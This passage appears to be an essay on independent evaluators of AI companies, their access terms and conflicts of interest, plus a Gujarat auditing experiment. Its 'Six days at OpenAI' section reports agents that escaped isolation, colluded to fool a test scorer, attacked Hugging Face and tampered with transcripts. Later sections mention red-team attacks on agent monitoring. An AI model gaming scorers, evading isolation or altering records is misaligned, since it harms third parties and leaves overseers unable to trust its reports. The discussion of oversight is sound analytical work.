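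Many people outside the safety team also deserve credit. The constitutional classifiers paper had dozens of authors, led by Mrinank Sharma, who resigned a year later, and the classifiers stayed in use after he left. Product engineers who usually built features did much of Anthropic's security work in spring 2026. Korbak and colleagues are unusually specific in crediting Jasmine Wang with coining "pacing", the term that both OpenAI and Amodei later used for slowing down. They may well be right, but a company can adopt an employee's term without changing its plans.

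## Outside evaluators and their own conflicts

Outsiders might provide evidence about AI companies that doesn't depend on the companies' own accounts. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams from outside organisations work in their offices and look at internal records and unreleased models. An embedded evaluator who owns no shares could offer first-hand knowledge without an insider's financial stake. But the company decides who comes in, what they see and how much they may publish, so evaluators have their own stake in being invited back.

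### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the most generous terms on 15 October 2026, for six METR staff. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can insist on redactions, only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

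Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. But a bank can't send its examiner away for writing an unwelcome report, and the regulator can punish the bank. METR is a non-profit that Anthropic invited in, and it has no power to punish anyone.

Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture doesn't fit that rule well, because it has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. In December 2025 it announced a business partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude.

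METR had been working at Anthropic for two months before the October announcement. From 12 August to 29 October, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

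METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Including other developers' models in one of its main calculations lowered that calculation's estimate from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

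Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns at the start that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". For this assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. It said it was removing information that could help other AI developers. METR could say that evidence was missing and list what kind, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. They have to trust METR's evaluators as they would an insider, though the evaluators don't own shares in Anthropic.

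### What an outsider added

In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR could also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall speed-up above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

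For its public statement, Anthropic chose the more reassuring of two accurate descriptions of an uncertain result, and outsiders could not have known that without seeing the private report. The choice may have been innocent, since "less than two" was also the company's best guess.

METR agreed with that report that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It had been harsher in May, when it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The earlier report relied partly on a survey of how staff used AI, which METR criticised for its sample size and question framing. These criticisms make METR's agreement that the July models posed a low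 risk more informative.

Under older terms, Anthropic could block a review altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under such a veto, with access only to the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to small changes that did not alter any conclusion. A veto can distort the record even if published reviews are unaffected, because the public may not hear about the reviews a company blocks.

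### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of a serious AI incident. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate roughly 1,200 agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack.

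The investigators also found out why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test in which some tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for ways to cheat. They believed an automated scorer would check how they had got their answers, so they worked together on ways to fool it. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had also tampered, on a small scale, with about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

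OpenAI chose the seven questions and the dates the investigators could cover. Earlier incidents, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent another attack were out of scope. The investigators therefore couldn't judge why on-call staff had let the agents continue in June, which is the part of the story most revealing about OpenAI's employees. They also couldn't run new experiments on the internal model most involved. They relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, although they considered those agents often unreliable.

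OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. METR says that, except where the report notes it, the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions. OpenAI also invited the team back twice after the planned two days, once to clear up questions about the data and once to supply a fuller set of transcripts, which it had little reason to do if it wanted only a favourable headline.

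METR disclosed a conflict of interest in a footnote. It depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It wrote that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stood by its conclusions. This disclosure is unusually frank, but METR could have underestimated the effect, as the hired appraisers of E-Settle did.

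### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four can publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Assessor | What it assesses | Access | Particular limits |
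|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model from that run, with training and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months, with selected released and unreleased models | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, or Apollo must establish it independently |
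| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models | It can publish nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working on site with Goodfire's software | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, gives the fullest account of its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, but it can ask for more during the pilot and will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over the company will see it in full.

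The ban on publishing results about internal models matters more than how short the visit is. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told reporters they feared their companies' unreleased models. Transluce will examine at least one such model at OpenAI, but if it finds the employees were right, it can tell only OpenAI and the committee.

Apollo's rule about employees reasonably stops an evaluator from publishing office rumors as findings. It also means that Apollo cannot publish an engineer's account of an ignored warning unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds it in the records. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement.

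Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because its findings are mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers. He cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but Goodfire also has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which might try to buy it again.

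Some outside work depends less on the evaluator's neutrality. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee published the results of three weeks spent attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and a METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year. Both tests found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. The companies' engineers can try each attack themselves, so it doesn't matter much who found it or why. A report of no vulnerabilities would require more trust, since the testers might not have looked hard enough.

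### What evaluators stand to gain or lose

METR has tried to avoid the most obvious conflict. Its website says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier companies or at their direction. This rule is expensive because Anthropic's staff have pledged a great deal of stock to charity, and many of them care about AI safety. An organisation that accepts their money has a reason to want Anthropic's share price to stay high. METR can afford to forgo these donations because other donors promised it around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

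The rule doesn't cover investors. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder has been Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Another supporter is Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, who signed a public statement in November 2026 that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". There is no sign that either donor has influenced METR's findings, and their interests in Anthropic seem opposed.

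Access is harder to replace than money. METR estimates that it received free model use worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone, and no donor could have bought it the internal transcripts. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, with six evaluators for about 5,300 Anthropic employees.

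Gyges also objects to evaluators' social ties to the labs. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. People also move between labs and evaluators, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR. Former insiders know where to look for problems, but they may find it hard to think badly of old friends. Moves in the other direction could matter more, because an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a financial stake in its goodwill even without owning shares. OpenAI's rules for its four assessors include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

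Evaluators also have incentives to find danger. Donors give to METR because they think AI might be dangerous, and Apollo markets a monitoring product called Watcher, which would be less attractive if agents always behaved well. Evaluators' warnings should therefore be discounted somewhat too, but these incentives are a weak reason to reject a finding backed by evidence.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the two METR staff who investigated the Hugging Face attack, wrote in a personal capacity that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make claims precise enough for an auditor to check. An evaluator has an obvious reason to present evaluation as a mature profession, so this admission deserves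 more weight than praise for the field would.

If Cotra is right, even a perfectly independent evaluator with full access could not certify that a model is safe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes, as a partial answer, that developers make definite safety claims and evaluators try to prove or disprove them. Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models, such as "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use", follow that plan. One clear counterexample would disprove that claim, but searching and finding none would only make it more likely to be true.

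### University researchers and industry money

Academics could be an alternative to evaluators who need an invitation, but many of them also have ties to the industry. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. It examined the records of computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies.

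That finding shows how common the ties are, but not how they affect anyone's conclusions. Most of these grants had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and "large technology companies" included many that don't develop frontier models. Later figures suggest that the ties have become closer. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of people who completed a doctorate in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A professor with no company funding may therefore still have students who hope to work at a lab and former students who already work at one.

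Company funding of academics weakens the comparison between insiders and academics in surveys. If company money affects both groups, their answers could agree because they share a bias. The comparison still has some value, because a research grant is a much smaller stake than $40 million in shares.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Buterin donated to, publishes grades for AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. Independent experts mark each company on dozens of indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and existential safety (readiness to control AI much more capable than people). In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety.

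The experts work from public documents and questionnaires the companies fill in themselves. In its 2025 answers, OpenAI listed the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its o3 model, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). A reader can confirm that such tests took place, but the index can't show what the testers were unable to see. A company that writes more about its precautions may also score better than an equally careful one that writes less.

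The institute has an interest in giving low grades, because they support its case that the companies can't be trusted with superintelligence. A general bias towards harshness would lower every grade but leave the order much the same, so the index is better evidence of how the companies compare than of how safe any of them is. Changing the order would take a bias for or against a particular company, and the institute's leaders are evidently not especially friendly towards the company they rank first.

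### "Not a safe AI company"

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Anthony Aguirre, who runs it, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a public attack on Anthropic, in November 2026. The Next Web reported it on 18 November, the day Anthropic set the price of its shares. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It says the company uses its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation led by Dan Hendrycks, organised the statement and counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

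Some signatories compete with Anthropic or could profit from its difficulties. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz run companies that develop computing hardware for AI, and Joseph Jacks invests in open-source software, which strict safety rules might burden. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which shares other developers' models. A month earlier, Anthropic had said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating its models, so Wolf may have risked a contract by signing.

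The campaigners who signed have a different interest. They include the heads of PauseAI and ControlAI, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes the development of superintelligence. Anthropic is a particular problem for such groups because a lab with a good reputation makes it easier for lawmakers to believe that somebody responsible is in charge. Mary Rasenberger signed as head of the Authors Guild, whose members object to AI companies' use of their books.

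Many others have no obvious stake, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The signatories also disagree about AI. Gary Marcus thinks fears of imminent extinction are absurd, while Roman Yampolskiy is among the most pessimistic researchers in the field. A shared movement or financial interest can't explain why such a varied group signed. But few of these people have seen Anthropic's internal records, so their agreement mostly shows how the company's public conduct looks to intelligent readers.

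Readers can judge that conduct for themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic did weaken its safety pledges by dropping its promise to pause, but "quietly" is unfair, because the company published the new policy and its staff defended it in public. The charge of racing is largely right about capabilities, although Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next model less than two weeks after the statement. Whether the regulation Anthropic wants is self-serving depends on its content, and Amodei's proposals that autumn would have bound Anthropic as well as its rivals.

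The conclusion is harder to assess because the statement doesn't define a safe AI company. If a safe company is one whose models pose no serious risk, no frontier developer qualifies, and Anthropic's own staff would agree. If the conclusion is that Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, the Future of Life Institute's own grades contradict it. The statement singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company, so the complaint is more about reputation than risk.

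Hendrycks has said that some organisations agreed with the statement in private but would not sign it because they feared for their relationships or funding. This is plausible, because Anthropic's employees could become some of the largest donors to AI safety, and a group that hopes for their money or needs access to Claude has a reason to keep quiet. However, Hendrycks did not name the groups, and a polite refusal can sound like agreement to the person who asked. The claim also suits a petition's organiser, because it suggests that the petition has more support than its signatures show.

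Hendrycks also has interests. He has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, for a salary of one dollar a year. In 2024, he gave up his stake in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety testing, after critics said he would profit from a safety law he supported. Giving up the stake is a reason to think he is sincere, but it doesn't show how many groups wanted to sign.

An anonymous poll could test his claim. A pollster trusted by both sides would ask the heads of AI safety organisations whether they agreed with the statement, whether they had signed it and how much of their budget came from people connected with AI companies. If groups with and without such funding agreed equally often, but those with it signed much less often, money would be a likely explanation for the difference.

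### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make outside assessors more honest comes from a field experiment in India. Large factories in Gujarat had to have their pollution audited every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years at about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. A separate team revisited some factories unannounced and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

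Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Even if the auditors never failed a clean factory, they must have passed at least 88% of the dirty ones (52 of every 59). A pass was therefore only about 1.14 times as likely for a clean factory as for a dirty one, and should have raised a reader's belief that the factory was clean from 41% to only 44%.

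Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to pass off a dirty factory as clean. If that reduction applied equally to particulates, they would have passed only about 18% of the dirty factories, and a pass would have raised a reader's confidence that a factory was clean from 41% to 80%. Auditors in both systems came from the same profession and had the same training, so the difference came from the system. The factories also polluted less, with the largest reductions at those that had polluted most.

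| Feature of the Gujarat trial | Closest equivalent for AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A lottery assigned auditors | The company chooses its evaluators, and OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends |
| A common pool paid them | Donors pay METR, and Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, but both rely on the companies for computing |
| A second team repeated some measurements | Nobody repeats the assessments, and redactions prevent readers from checking them |
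| Accurate auditors earned more in the second year | None |

METR's funding is thus already closer to the Gujarat system than to the system Gujarat replaced. The other features are mostly missing. Random assignment needs several organisations able to do the same job, and few can yet assess a frontier model. Repeat measurements would be easier to arrange. A company could give two evaluators the same records and the same question, and let neither see the other's answer until both had finished. OpenAI has instead given its four assessors four different tasks, which covers more ground but makes it impossible to notice by comparison when one of them has been too lenient. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

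The comparison has limits. The trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much the lottery would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Smoke also has a legal limit and instruments that measure it, whereas Cotra argues that the risk of losing control of AI has neither. Factories had a reason to pollute less once the reports became honest, because the state's pollution regulator could fine or close them. No regulator enforces METR's findings in the same way. An honest report can embarrass Anthropic or OpenAI, but the company still decides whether to act on it.

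### Evaluating companies, not employees

None of these arrangements assesses individual employees' contributions. METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, Apollo is looking for models that work against their developers, and the AI Safety Index grades whole companies. An evaluator might conclude that OpenAI's monitoring has improved without learning whether the head of the monitoring team, a junior engineer or the Hugging Face attack led to the improvement.

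Embedded evaluators are nevertheless the outsiders best placed to estimate an employee's effect. METR's staff at Anthropic can talk to employees and use internal tools, so they could keep a decision log with dated predictions or see how a team's work changed while one member was away. That would require a different agreement. Employees would need assurance that their managers would not see the results, and they might speak less freely to an evaluator who was also judging them. An evaluator who depended on those employees for information about the models would also have a new conflict of interest, because estimating that someone had little effect could lose the evaluator a source.
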